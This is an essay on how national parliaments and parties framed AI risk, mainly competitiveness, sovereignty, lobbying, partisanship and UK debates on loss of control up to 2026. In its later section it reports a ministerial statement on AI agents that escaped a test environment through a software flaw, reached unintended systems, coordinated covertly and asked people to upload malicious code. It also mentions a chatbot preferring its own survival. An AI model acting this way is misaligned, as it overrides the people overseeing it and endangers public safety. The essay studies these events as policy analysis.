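Competitiveness means growing faster than rivals, and it hardly matters whose technology a country uses to do so. Technological sovereignty means depending less on foreign firms or states. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines the AI version as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, and calls its costs enormous. The two aims can conflict. A German toolmaker that rents the best American model may overtake its competitors but make Germany more dependent.

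American senators mostly talk about competitiveness, presumably because the leading companies are already American. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, told the May 2025 hearing, "I am all for winning." She and Cruz disagreed about how to win. She wanted federal standards and research money, while he wanted less government involvement.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, appealed to both competitiveness and sovereignty on 20 March 2026, when the Bundestag debated a bill to apply the EU's AI Act. According to the official transcript, the *Stenografischer Bericht* (2026), he began with competitiveness, describing a Munich founder whose first customer was in the United States because the legal framework there was quicker. He then said that Germany must not merely buy AI: "We must build it ourselves." He warned that if Germans regulated every risk away from the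 outset, others would set the standards.

Wildberger also came close to the subject of misalignment. He said that AI differs from ordinary tools because it reasons, plans and acts, and that the values people build into it determine whose interests it serves. Someone worried about loss of control would then have asked what happens if developers fail to build those values in, but Wildberger turned to growth and jobs. Later, after speaking about children who let chatbots do their thinking, he said, "Safety is our moat", meaning that trustworthy products would protect German firms from competitors.

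In France, the chair of the economic affairs committee told the AI minister on 13 January 2026 that the subject was essential "for economic prosperity as much as for the sovereignty of our country" (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 41* (2026)). French deputies also held an inquiry into digital dependence that year. Its title refers to "the risks for the independence of France", which are risks from abroad (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026)). When the AI company Mistral gave evidence on 12 May, the deputy in the chair told its representatives that "many hopes rest on you" and asked what strengths France and Europe had in "the race for AI" (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026)).

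### Rules on foreign models, or more money?

In countries that distrust foreign AI, politicians usually ask for investment rather than strict rules on foreign models. In its 2025 report on Europe's digital progress, the European Commission called for public and private money to secure technological sovereignty, according to *Sovereign AI* (2025). In Austria's upper house on 3 June 2026, one speaker said that digital sovereignty means building skills, enabling innovation and giving firms the chance to grow, and another insisted that it is "not protectionism" (Austrian Parliament, 2026).

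A motion by Germany's Greens is a good test of whether concern for sovereignty crowds out catastrophic risk, because the party generally likes regulation. In June 2026 the US government put Anthropic's newest models under export controls, which cut off foreign users. The motion, *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* (Lenhard, Detzer et al., 2026), described this as a wake-up call for Europe and made 15 demands. The first was for at least €100 billion for AI and related technology, and later ones covered government purchasing, vouchers for small firms, faster visas and more computing power. A few of the demands are rules, such as keeping European industrial data on European servers, but none would restrict what a foreign model may do, and none mentions loss of control. The Greens still supported regulation and had set out their demands on trustworthy AI in a separate motion in October 2025, but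 their motion on sovereignty mostly called for Europe to build more.

Sovereignty does sometimes lead to rules. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes one version of it centred on controlling the flow of data across borders. A developer could follow every such rule and still lose control of its model, because where data is stored has little to do with whether people can switch the system off. National champions are another obstacle. A limit on the most capable models would apply to Mistral as well as OpenAI, and a parliament that has placed its hopes in Mistral is unlikely to welcome one.

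Sovereignty is a reason to worry about loss of control, because a country that relies on a foreign AI system nobody can restrain has lost more of its independence than one that only pays American prices. Wildberger didn't make this argument, and none of the Greens' 15 demands is based on it.

### Who gets to see ministers

British ministers hear about AI far more from the industry than from anyone else. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings across all departments from October 2024 to December 2025. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI, they counted 314, or about five a week, with 8.7 industry voices for each voice from outside industry. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry combined and none for ControlAI.

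The numbers don't quite add up. A ratio of 8.7 to 1 and 28 outside meetings would imply about 244 with industry, which leaves some 40 of the 314 in neither group. The ratio also depends on who counts as industry. In October 2025 the technology secretary met Universal Music Group to discuss AI and copyright, according to the register of meetings from DSIT (2026). Universal is a business, but its interests may be opposed to Google's.

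The two authors call their total a minimum, because ministers' advisers don't have to disclose whom they meet and informal contact leaves no record. They say that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and is not by itself evidence of undue influence. They also concede that industry's access to ministers isn't directly comparable with ControlAI's briefings, which were aimed at backbenchers. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI was able to comment on a draft. Their post ends by recommending that people give ControlAI more money.

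A separate count is consistent with this. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* found that ministers held 90 meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft between July and December 2024. Senior officials held another 47 with the same firms, and ministers held 24 with two lobby groups. These meetings covered technology in general, so they can't confirm the 8.7 to 1 figure. In the Lords, Baroness Jones called the claim that the government "only ever listens to big tech" unfair and unfounded.

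The content of these meetings matters more than their number, but the registers give only a line on each. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, met Anthropic, AMD and Microsoft on 6 January 2025 about the government's plan for AI growth, and met Google the next day (DSIT (2025)). His officials had met Anthropic in December 2024 to discuss its AI agents and their possible uses in public services, according to UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025). The stated purposes are mostly about using AI. But the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so an "industry voice" may also have warned a minister about loss of control at a meeting listed for another purpose.

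The meetings can only partly explain the parliamentary record. They may help explain why ministers answer worried MPs by talking about growth. They explain little about backbenchers, whose own meetings nobody has to disclose. The count also begins in October 2024, too late to explain most of the silence of 2023 and 2024.

### When the race argument lets the danger in

Countries in an ordinary arms race assume that they can control their own weapons. If developers might lose control of an AI system, an escaped system would threaten Americans whether it was built in China or the United States. Beall (2025), a witness at a House hearing on China, told members that the United States was in two races, one for commercial dominance and one towards superintelligence. This distinction lets members who are tough on China raise loss of control without seeming to argue for letting China win.

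On 25 February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that the United States should not compete with China or anyone else to be first "to build an AI that destroys the planet", and added, "That is not a race anyone should win" (Congressional Record (2026)). He could be sure that his colleagues knew which race he meant. Because the race framing is so familiar, its opponents can also use it, reversing it in a single sentence.

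In 2023 Blumenthal thought a pause would never happen, and two years later he and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that defines loss of control. He had evidently found an option between stopping AI and leaving it alone. People who make the race argument treat every rule as a delay, which makes that option harder to see.

Congress was one of the first legislatures where loss of control became a prominent subject, though it should have been among the last if race language reliably silenced legislators. That language hadn't faded by then. Coons, who had worried about Chinese AI in 2023, joined the Republican Tom Cotton in a resolution on American dominance in AI, saying that the country's "prosperity and safety rests on our ability to win the AI race" (WGMD's *Senators Coons and Cotton Lead Bipartisan Push to Protect U.S. Dominance*). Competition clearly didn't keep the subject out of Congress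 for good, but the comparison with other legislatures isn't clean, because the United States also has the companies, the whistleblowers and many of the campaigners.

Members were not simply repeating what voters wanted, either. Roll Call cites a spring 2025 survey in which 37 per cent of Americans called US leadership in AI "critical". In another survey, from March 2026, 80 per cent said they were concerned about AI.

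Competition probably has more effect on what worried legislators ask for. An amateur survey in January 2026 found about 20 members of Congress who took very advanced AI seriously, and about a third of them seemed to care mainly about beating China. At a Senate hearing that June, members of both parties said America would lose its edge without stronger safeguards around AI, and they discussed tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China (New Kerala's *US Senate Hearing Highlights AI Race With China, Bipartisan Concerns* (2026)). Such controls might slow a Chinese laboratory down, but they would not stop an American one from losing control of its own system.

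## The case that parties turn AI into disputes they already have

Politicians were already arguing about competition with China, jobs, policing, corporate power and the size of government when AI came along, and much of what they say about AI belongs to one of these disputes. Catastrophic risk doesn't clearly belong to any of them, which may help explain why it came up so rarely.

Saliency theory and the closely related idea of issue ownership, whose best-known version John Petrocik set out in 1996, would both predict that parties turn AI into disputes they already have. If a party gains from talking about the issues it owns, such as health care for many left-wing parties and crime for many right-wing ones, its politicians have a good reason to connect any unfamiliar subject to one of those issues. A social democrat can present AI as a question about jobs, a civil libertarian as one about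 privacy, and a nationalist as one about the country's standing in the world. Chueri and Törnberg cite earlier research on digital policy suggesting that parties often avoid a technological subject while it is unclear which party owns it, and fall back on their ideology once they take it up.

No party has claimed catastrophic risk as its issue, and the most obvious remedy, strict limits on the most powerful models, divides people who usually agree. Someone on the left may favor restraining large companies but want public investment in AI, and a conservative may take threats to national security seriously but dislike regulation. A party leader would therefore find it hard to say which voters the subject would win.

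### Left and right on AI and work

The best evidence on how parties talk about AI comes from the 33-parliament data, though only for speeches about work. Chueri and Törnberg grouped parties from different countries into seven families by ideology, and could assign 85.5 per cent of the speeches to a family. They then estimated how often each family called AI a threat or an opportunity, using a statistical model that accounts for differences in pessimism between countries. A speech could call AI both, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

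| Party family | What AI means for work, in speeches with a clear view | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about nine in ten, opportunity in fewer than one in three | Regulation |
| Green | Threat more often than opportunity | Regulation and investment about equally |
| Social democratic | Threat and opportunity about equally | Investment |
| Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical right | Opportunity in 80–86 per cent, threat in around a third | Investment |

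Liberals talk about AI and work slightly more than the other party families, and greens and the radical left slightly less, but the estimates overlap so much that Chueri and Törnberg conclude that "no family clearly owns the issue in terms of attention". All the families raise the subject, but they disagree about what it means. Their similar levels of attention fit poorly with the simplest version of issue ownership, in which parties of the left would raise the subject more than their rivals because they have a reputation for protecting workers.

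The radical right provides the most informative test. Chueri and Törnberg found that radical-right parties sound like the mainstream right when they talk about AI. These parties seem to have a strong reason to attack it, since several studies have linked exposure to automation with support for them. Chueri and Törnberg had reasoned that the parties would call AI a threat if they followed their voters' exposure, and would sound like the mainstream right if they followed their usual vocabulary. The parties' familiar themes of national strength and falling behind suit a speech in favour of AI much better than one about workplace safeguards.

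Social democrats fit the theory less well. They have long presented themselves as defenders of workers, yet they called for investment more often than regulation. Chueri and Törnberg suggest this is partly because "investment" includes public spending and industrial strategy, which the left can support as easily as the right. A party's reputation limits what its members are likely to say about AI but still leaves them a lot of choice.

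These results don't measure talk of catastrophic risk, but they suggest why it would struggle to find a party to take it up. Radical left parties are the most willing to call AI dangerous, but they already have an argument about employers and lost jobs and don't need extinction to make their case. Conservatives might be more receptive to a danger that sounds like a national security issue, though they mostly describe AI as an opportunity.

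Being in government is also linked to how parties talk about AI, though less strongly than ideology. After allowing for party family, country and year, Chueri and Törnberg found that government parties were somewhat more likely to call AI an opportunity and ask for investment, while opposition parties were more likely to call it a threat and ask for regulation. The comparison can't show that taking office changes anyone's mind. But the pattern is consistent with the incentives of governments, since ministers responsible for growth have reasons to sound calm about AI, and governments buy AI systems for hospitals and tax offices. If the same pattern holds for warnings about loss of control, governments will be less likely than opposition parties to repeat them in public, even though they are better placed to act on them.

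### Why facial recognition was easier to debate than extinction

On 13 June 2023, two weeks after the *Statement on AI Risk*, the European Parliament debated the AI Act. Although the Parliament isn't a national legislature, its members come from national parties and sit in groups that roughly match the party families. The official record, the European Parliament's *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga (díospóireacht)* (2023), has an Irish title but prints each speech in the language the member spoke.

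Much of the debate was about facial recognition. The draft banned police from using it to identify people in public places, and the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) wanted exceptions. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate, asked members to picture the worst politician in their country with a remote control for such spying. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said facial recognition was very handy for unlocking a phone, but that using it to watch people in public was something Europeans knew from China. Cornelia Ernst of The Left wanted a complete ban, including on searches of old footage.

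On the other side, the EPP's Jeroen Lenaers said that 76 per cent of abducted children who don't survive die within the first three hours. Arba Kokalari, from the same group, urged members to protect citizens and not terrorists. Javier Zarzalejos, also of the EPP, complained that opponents kept bringing up China to silence legitimate concerns about security.

Europeans have argued about police powers and civil liberties for generations, and any of these speakers could have adapted a speech about wiretaps. They also had law to build on, since the EU already protects personal data and fundamental rights, and a specific amendment to vote on the next day. Members kept the ban and approved their position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. Organised campaigners were watching, and Amnesty International (2023) welcomed the result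 within hours and called for the final Act to keep the ban. None of this existed for loss of control, so a member raising it would have had to explain the danger, the remedy and who was asking for it.

Positions on the bill did not always follow party lines. Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the conservative ECR group, usually opposed EU legislation but supported this bill, and he warned that exceptions always open doors. The final Act lets police use live facial recognition in some cases. In 2024 the radical-right ID group voted for it and The Left was the only group to oppose it, according to the voting records in Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier's *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025).

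In the same debate, Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat and one of the two members in charge of the bill, did mention extinction in his first sentence, as one of the alarms about AI then circulating. He said the alarms often came from the big technology companies themselves, and that Europe had meanwhile been working on existing risks, not futuristic ones.

Other members took the idea more seriously but quickly turned it into a different issue. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, said that half of AI researchers in a 2022 survey had put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10 per cent, and asked who would board a plane with those odds. She said the AI Act would do for AI what safety rules do for flying, but then described the dangers of disinformation and deepfakes rather than loss of control.

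Philippe Olivier, of France's radical right, told the chamber that specialists expected machines to overtake human intelligence in 2029 and to be a billion times more intelligent than all human brains by 2045. He complained that Europe had missed every technological turning point for thirty years and was becoming a digital third world. He didn't ask whether anybody could control such a machine, and he mentioned extinction only when he accused the Greens of dreaming about it.

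The members plainly knew about the warnings, so ignorance doesn't explain these speeches. Each had three minutes or less to speak on a bill, and each moved on to a subject on which their party already had something to say. A single debate can't show how common this was, but it does show that a member can mention extinction and add almost nothing to the discussion of it.

### Attacks on companies and attacks on experts

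Populist politicians claim to speak for ordinary people against an elite. With AI, they can attack at least two elites, technology companies and experts. Attacking the companies can bring catastrophic risk into a debate, because someone who distrusts them has a reason to think they might build something dangerous and release it anyway. Politicians who attack experts are more likely to keep the risk out of debate, because they treat the warnings as self-serving or hysterical.

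Attacks on companies were common in the European debate, on both left and right. Kim Van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked whether members wanted to leave the future of society to big technology companies in the name of innovation. Anders Vistisen, of the Danish radical right, said that EU rules had led technology giants to censor their users. Van Sparrentak was mainly concerned with surveillance and human rights, and Vistisen with free speech, rather than with catastrophe. Their parties had taken up these causes long before AI.

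Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who shared responsibility for the bill with Benifei, came closer. He told members that "the digital giants out there" were "fearing their own products", and used this as an argument for binding rules. Benifei had just used nearly the same observation to set the warnings aside. Many of the best-known people warning of extinction run AI companies, so a speaker who distrusts those companies can either take the warning as an admission of danger or dismiss it as advertising.

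American politicians make the link to catastrophe more directly, and Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley have each done so in a way that suits their existing politics. In October 2025 Sanders, on the left, published a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. Four months later he told the Senate that AI could destroy the planet. Hawley, on the right, has said, "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist," which makes the danger of AI part of a dispute about national identity and human nature that many conservative voters already care about.

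Clear attacks on experts are harder to find in the European debate. Axel Voss of the EPP complained that many proposals were driven by fear, but he was criticising other politicians. The members who might have been expected to dismiss experts mostly cited their warnings instead. Milan Uhrík, a Slovak nationalist who had programmed AI during his doctoral studies, described a Microsoft chatbot that said it would choose its own survival over a human's, and urged members to take scientists' warnings seriously. Francesca Donato, an Italian who, like Uhrík, belonged to no political group, said that doubts remained about AI developing out of control and cited a call for a moratorium by more than 1,000 experts and entrepreneurs, including Elon Musk.

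Alessandro Panza, from Italy's radical-right League, also cited Musk, along with Sam Altman, and spoke of AI's "enormous destructive potential". He then warned the EU against its eagerness to regulate and recommended using AI to fight terrorism. Donato and Panza may have been more comfortable citing Musk than a university professor, so their speeches are weak evidence of respect for scientists in general. But they count against the assumption that the populist right always dismisses the danger.

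No study appears to have coded anti-expert appeals in parliamentary debates on AI, and Chueri and Törnberg didn't code populist appeals. Such a study could build on *The Sound of Populism* (2025), which uses 8,795 sentences from German parliamentary debates between 2013 and 2021. Five annotators labelled the sentences for anti-elitism and for people-centrism, or appeals to ordinary people. A sentence counts as anti-elitist if even one annotator labelled it that way, which is a low bar. The label also doesn't distinguish an attack on Google from an attack on a professor, which a study of AI would need to do. Without such a study, claims about how often populism keeps catastrophic risk out of debate are guesses.

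### How AI became partisan in the American states

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how new issues become part of existing political disputes. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 American state legislators and got 129 replies. They also examined the testimony, speeches and votes on four sets of state AI rules that became law between 2019 and 2022. A response rate of about 2 per cent is a weak basis for precise figures, and the replies all came before ChatGPT, but the case studies show the process unusually clearly.

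The best example is from Idaho, where in 2019 a Republican, Greg Chaney, proposed a bill on software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. Its supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents replied that the problem was theoretical, or that the existing bail system was worse. Chaney and his allies then argued instead that nobody could see inside the "black box". Legislators removed the requirement to prove the software free of bias, kept the public's right to inspect it, and passed the bill unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers had helped draft the bill, because its members would lose business if the software led to more releases.

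In Illinois, members of both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI was analysing their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment made some employers report applicants' race, and a small group of Republicans voted against it. Colorado's 2021 law on AI in insurance pricing was about discrimination. It set insurers against civil rights and consumer groups, and passed on a party-line vote. Colorado's restrictions on facial recognition by police and schools the next year were stronger, but some Republicans supported them. Six academics had testified in favour.

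Jacobson and colleagues draw on cases like these to identify four things that can set the parties against each other: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who testifies, and which policy area the issue ends up in. They call choosing the policy area "subsystem shopping". For example, a legislator who wants to regulate police software may do better to present it as an issue of government technology use than of criminal justice, where the parties have already taken sides.

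By this reasoning, catastrophic risk should have been one of the easier AI subjects for the two parties to agree on. The problem is new and technical, prominent academics back the concern, and it has little to do with race or welfare. Neither party had claimed the subject, which made it unattractive to party leaders but also gave neither party a reason to oppose it on principle. In the survey, 73 per cent of legislators called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, with only a six-point gap between the parties.

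The parties disagreed more about what to do. Among Democrats, 67 per cent chose formal government regulation, but only 38 per cent of Republicans did, and most Republicans preferred something looser. On autonomous weapons, 65 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans thought that the risks outweighed the benefits. Someone who used military robots to introduce the risk of losing control of AI would therefore have started with a partisan issue. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accepted light rules to prevent heavier ones and Democrats accepted them as a first step.

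The survey is also the closest available measure of how the parties regard experts. Asked whom they should listen to about AI, Republican legislators ranked private companies far higher than Democrats did, and academics slightly lower. But on the ethical and social implications of AI, both parties ranked academics second out of seven groups. At least in 2021, hostility to experts was not a serious obstacle in American state politics.

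In Congress, the parties had begun to diverge on AI by January 2026. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an amateur survey of members' public statements, shows no obvious party split in who takes very advanced AI seriously. But of the 14 members on its list who showed at least some concern about safety, ten were Democrats, counting the independent Bernie Sanders, and four were Republicans. Six of the seven who cared mainly about beating China were Republicans. The numbers are small, but they suggest that Republicans and Democrats who believed the same thing about the technology drew different conclusions from it, roughly in line with their parties' existing concerns.

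### What American voters wanted in 2026

A party that voters clearly trusted on AI would have had a reason to talk about it more, but two American polls in 2026 showed no clear favourite. In an NBC News survey that The Washington Times (2026) reported in March, voters trusted neither party to handle AI adequately. A Fox News poll in April put Democrats ahead by 51 per cent to 46, within the margin of error.

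Republicans had a small edge on AI in a September New York Times/Siena poll, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). Two weeks later, Democrats led 42 to 29 in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). They also had a small lead in October in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

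Most of these polls lean towards the Democrats, but not by enough to call AI their issue. In Quinnipiac's poll, 29 per cent of voters either saw no difference between the parties on AI or had no opinion, compared with 9 per cent on immigration. Opinion about the technology itself also moves quickly. Navigator Research found that 42 per cent viewed AI favourably and 51 per cent unfavourably in September. A month later, 46 per cent viewed it favourably and 45 per cent unfavourably.

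Voters were much clearer about wanting caution. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2025) reported in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. By October 2026, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In the Quinnipiac poll, 71 per cent preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails.

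When politicians in the 33-parliament data spoke about AI and work, they mostly asked for investment instead, and the Americans were especially optimistic. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the public may be more uneasy about AI than party positions reflect, but they warn that their data can't establish this, because surveys and speeches cover different people, countries and periods. Voters can also want both investment and caution, but respondents to the Fox News question had to choose. These polls provide little evidence about catastrophic risk, since someone who wants stricter guardrails may be thinking of deepfakes or a child's homework. Polls from 2026 also can't show that legislators were ignoring the public in 2023.

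Party differences among voters are growing. Republicans rated OpenAI's reputation one point higher than Democrats did in 2024, and by May 2026 the gap was 12 points, according to Axios (2026). In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. These gaps make it easier for each party to settle into a position, and harder for a Republican who worries about losing control of AI to say so without seeming to side with Democrats.

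Voters in both parties tend to oppose having data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on, in their communities. According to the UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 11 per cent of Americans would support one in their community and 65 per cent would oppose it. Even Republicans were against it by 52 per cent to 18. Opponents' reasons included electricity bills, land and water, and a general distrust of AI and the industry. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already announced a bill in March 2026 to halt new data centres. Local politicians know how to oppose unpopular buildings, and they can oppose a data centre without having any opinion about superintelligence.

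## How loss of control entered debate in the British Parliament

No British party made the risk of losing control of AI its own issue, and most of the members who first pressed it were backbenchers or came from very small parties. They included Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP; Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru; Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative backbencher in the Lords; and Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher in the Commons. Mohamed, Lake and Fairfax had all made speeches about it by January 2026. Ministers did not make a statement dedicated to the subject until September, after AI agents had broken out of their test environments over the summer.

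### Scattered remarks

In 2023 the British government did more about loss of control than Parliament, where members made only scattered remarks about it. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the Bletchley Park summit and founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

Fairfax had worried about the subject for longer than most. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), he told peers in January 2026 that he had spoken on it two years earlier, quoting Dylan Thomas on the dying of the light. He had first raised it as a hereditary peer in his twenties, after reading a book by an Oxford astrophysicist. Other peers touched on it in November 2024 while debating the committee report on large language models.

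### Sixteen speeches in December 2025

Mohamed opened the Westminster Hall debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 by promising "the good, the bad and the potential end of the world". He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the danger, described tests in which AI models had deceived people, and asked for an AI bill. Parallel Parliament has the full transcript, so readers can check how many colleagues took up his subject.

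A simple method is to give each of the 16 members who made a speech one main frame, the subject that takes up most of the speech apart from the courtesies. If two subjects take up about the same space, the speaker's requests to the minister determine the frame. A separate column records whether the member mentioned superintelligence, existential risk or losing control of AI, even in passing. The tally leaves out the chair and four members who only interrupted others' speeches, none of whom raised loss of control.

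| Speaker | Party | Main frame | Any mention of loss of control, superintelligence or existential risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iqbal Mohamed | Independent | Loss of control | Yes |
| Ben Lake | Plaid Cymru | Loss of control | Yes |
| Sarah Russell | Labour | Present harm: gender bias | Yes |
| Ayoub Khan | Independent | Present harm: misinformation | Yes |
| Victoria Collins | Liberal Democrat | Present harm: chatbots, deepfakes, fraud | Yes |
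| Shockat Adam | Independent | Present harm: bias, deepfakes | No |
| Emily Darlington | Labour | Present harm: chatbots and children | No |
| Anneliese Dodds | Labour | Present harm: chatbots, hateful content | No |
| Jim Shannon | Democratic Unionist | Present harm: fraud | No |
| Neil Duncan-Jordan | Labour | Work: lost jobs | Yes |
| Chris Evans | Labour | Work: novelists' livelihoods | No |
| Ben Spencer | Conservative | Benefits: growth, national competition | Yes |
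| Luke Charters | Labour | Benefits: AI in schools | No |
| Kanishka Narayan | Labour (minister) | Benefits: growth | No |
| Mark Sewards | Labour | Benefits: room for firms to experiment | No |
| Martin Wrigley | Liberal Democrat | Benefits: avoiding heavy regulation | No |

Seven members spoke mainly about present harms, five about benefits, two about work and two about loss of control. A second coder might classify a few of them differently. Charters, for instance, spent nearly as long on chatbots that give medical advice as on teaching children to use AI. But any coder would struggle to count more than three members as speaking mainly about loss of control, even though Mohamed had defined the debate partly in those terms.

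The last column, however, shows that seven of the 16 at least touched on the subject. Russell worried about "unleashing technologies that appear to be able to self-replicate", then spent most of her three minutes on gender bias. Khan began with artificial general intelligence and moved on to automated accounts that spread false stories. European Parliament members had done much the same in 2023. Counting mentions instead of main frames would therefore more than triple the apparent interest in loss of control.

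A broader definition that covered catastrophic risk in general would raise the number again, to nine. It would include Adam, who mentioned a Californian bill on catastrophic harm, and Narayan, the minister, who mentioned safeguards against biological weapons.

Lake made the most specific request, asking the government to call another summit and work towards a global ban on superintelligence until people knew how to control it. Narayan's reply covered new "AI growth zones", chatbots and the principle that existing regulators should deal with most AI "at the point of use", such as in a hospital or a bank. He praised AISI for testing more than 30 models but did not mention the possibility of losing control of one.

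Shannon's speech suggests that so many members preferred to discuss present harms because constituents brought them those problems, not problems caused by superintelligence. He admitted that he knew very little about AI, but said that people came to his office every day, most of them elderly or vulnerable, to ask whether a message they had received was a fraud.

### A different question in the Lords

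Fairfax got his debate on 8 January 2026, in a committee room away from the main Lords chamber. His question quoted MI5's warning about AI that might evade human control. By the same rules as in the table, eight of the 13 speakers framed the issue mainly as loss of control. Three of those eight (Baroness Foster, Lord Clement-Jones and Viscount Camrose) were hard to classify, but even without them the share is three times what it was in December.

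Nothing dramatic happened in the four weeks over Christmas that separated the debates, so the difference between them most likely came from the wording. "AI safety" gave members a reason to bring up nearly any harm, whereas Fairfax's question was about control, and peers interested in other subjects had less reason to attend. Peers also have no constituents to raise problems such as suspicious text messages with them. A researcher who compared only these two debates might therefore mistake what was mostly a change in the question for a surge in concern.

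The speeches were also more specific. Fairfax asked the government to say publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and to seek an international ban. Lord Goldsmith asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. Baroness Harding wanted something like Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into human embryo research. Warnock's group proposed a 14-day limit at a time when scientists could keep an embryo alive for only a couple of days, and the rule has lasted 40 years. Harding argued that Parliament can decide what people should do with a technology before they are able to do it.

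Baroness Kidron connected loss of control to sovereignty, which German and French politicians had mostly failed to do. She worried mainly about Britain's dependence on American firms, and argued that people would lose control of AI because they had built systems in which "no one can intervene in time", rather than because it had suddenly become clever. Baroness Bennett, a Green, doubted that today's kind of AI would reach human-level intelligence, and talked about power cuts and undersea cables.

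Lord Leong, answering for the government, had to discuss control because the question was about it. He said that AI must work at a speed "within human control" and that £15 million would go to research on keeping advanced systems controllable. But he also defended regulation at the point of use. When Clement-Jones asked whether that gave the developers of general AI "a free pass", Leong said the government was still working out at which level to regulate.

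Three weeks later, peers debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. In March, the "kill-switch" amendment (NC12) to the government's cybersecurity bill would have created emergency shutdown powers. The Commons evidently didn't adopt it, since its sponsor then turned to the Lords. Unlike Mohamed's December motion, the amendment proposed a specific legal power that members could debate.

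The government's answers hardly changed between May and July that year. On 20 May an MP asked whether voluntary agreements were enough, given warnings of "existential risks on a par with nuclear or biological threats". The minister replied that rules already applied at the point of use and that a new Act let the government regulate more chatbots, according to Westminster Brief, a website that republishes parliamentary exchanges. On 4 June peers debated the case for a bill covering AI in every sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026). When a peer asked on 16 July whether Britain would follow Australia in adopting mandatory AI standards, the government's reply was about "sovereign capabilities" and growth zones (Parallel Parliament).

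### The September statement

In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told the Commons on 7 September that AI agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended" in several cases over the summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported incidents. In each, people had given an agent a task and left it alone for hours or days.

One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Others got into real systems that nobody had meant them to reach. In one case, hundreds of agents set up their own channels to coordinate over several days. Some tried to get people to do things for them, and Narayan gave the example of uploading malicious code to the internet.

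He also gave reasons not to panic. All the incidents happened during testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately lowered. Some tasks were impossible as instructed, and some models had been told they were in a simulation and continued to act on that premise after reaching the real internet. Existing best practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. On the scale that researchers at Apollo Research have proposed, they look like "deviation" or at most "bounded" loss of control, because people regained control.

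Narayan said in the statement that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cybersecurity standards, which is less reassuring than he perhaps intended. It is consistent with his claim about best practice only if those standards require much less than best practice does.

Narayan warned that if AI's abilities advance faster than the techniques for controlling it, this could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security. He listed £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents. The money came from the Defence Investment Plan, so ministers may have decided on some of it before the incidents.

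This was a written statement, so no MP could question him about it on the spot. He did not use the words "loss of control", "superintelligence" or "extinction", so a keyword search for those terms would miss the most detailed account a British minister had given Parliament of AI agents getting out of control.

Not all of the government changed its tone at once. On 11 September, Goldsmith asked about international action on superintelligent AI. In its reply on 28 September, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, the Foreign Office didn't mention superintelligence and repeated that existing regulators should handle most AI at the point of use.

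By 12 October ministers had gone a little further. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, began with deepfakes and cyberattacks but told MPs that the country must prepare for "serious incidents" in which AI systems act beyond their instructions. He said the government could not rely solely on AI companies to judge the risks of their products. He also promised to consider whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services, which had been roughly the purpose of NC12 seven months earlier.

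### A bill, a letter and a debate with two dates

Sobel introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September, the day after Narayan's first statement. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech proposing a new law. According to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026), the bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". MPs must give several days' notice of such bills, so Sobel can't have written it in reply to the statement, though he may well have had the summer's incidents in mind.

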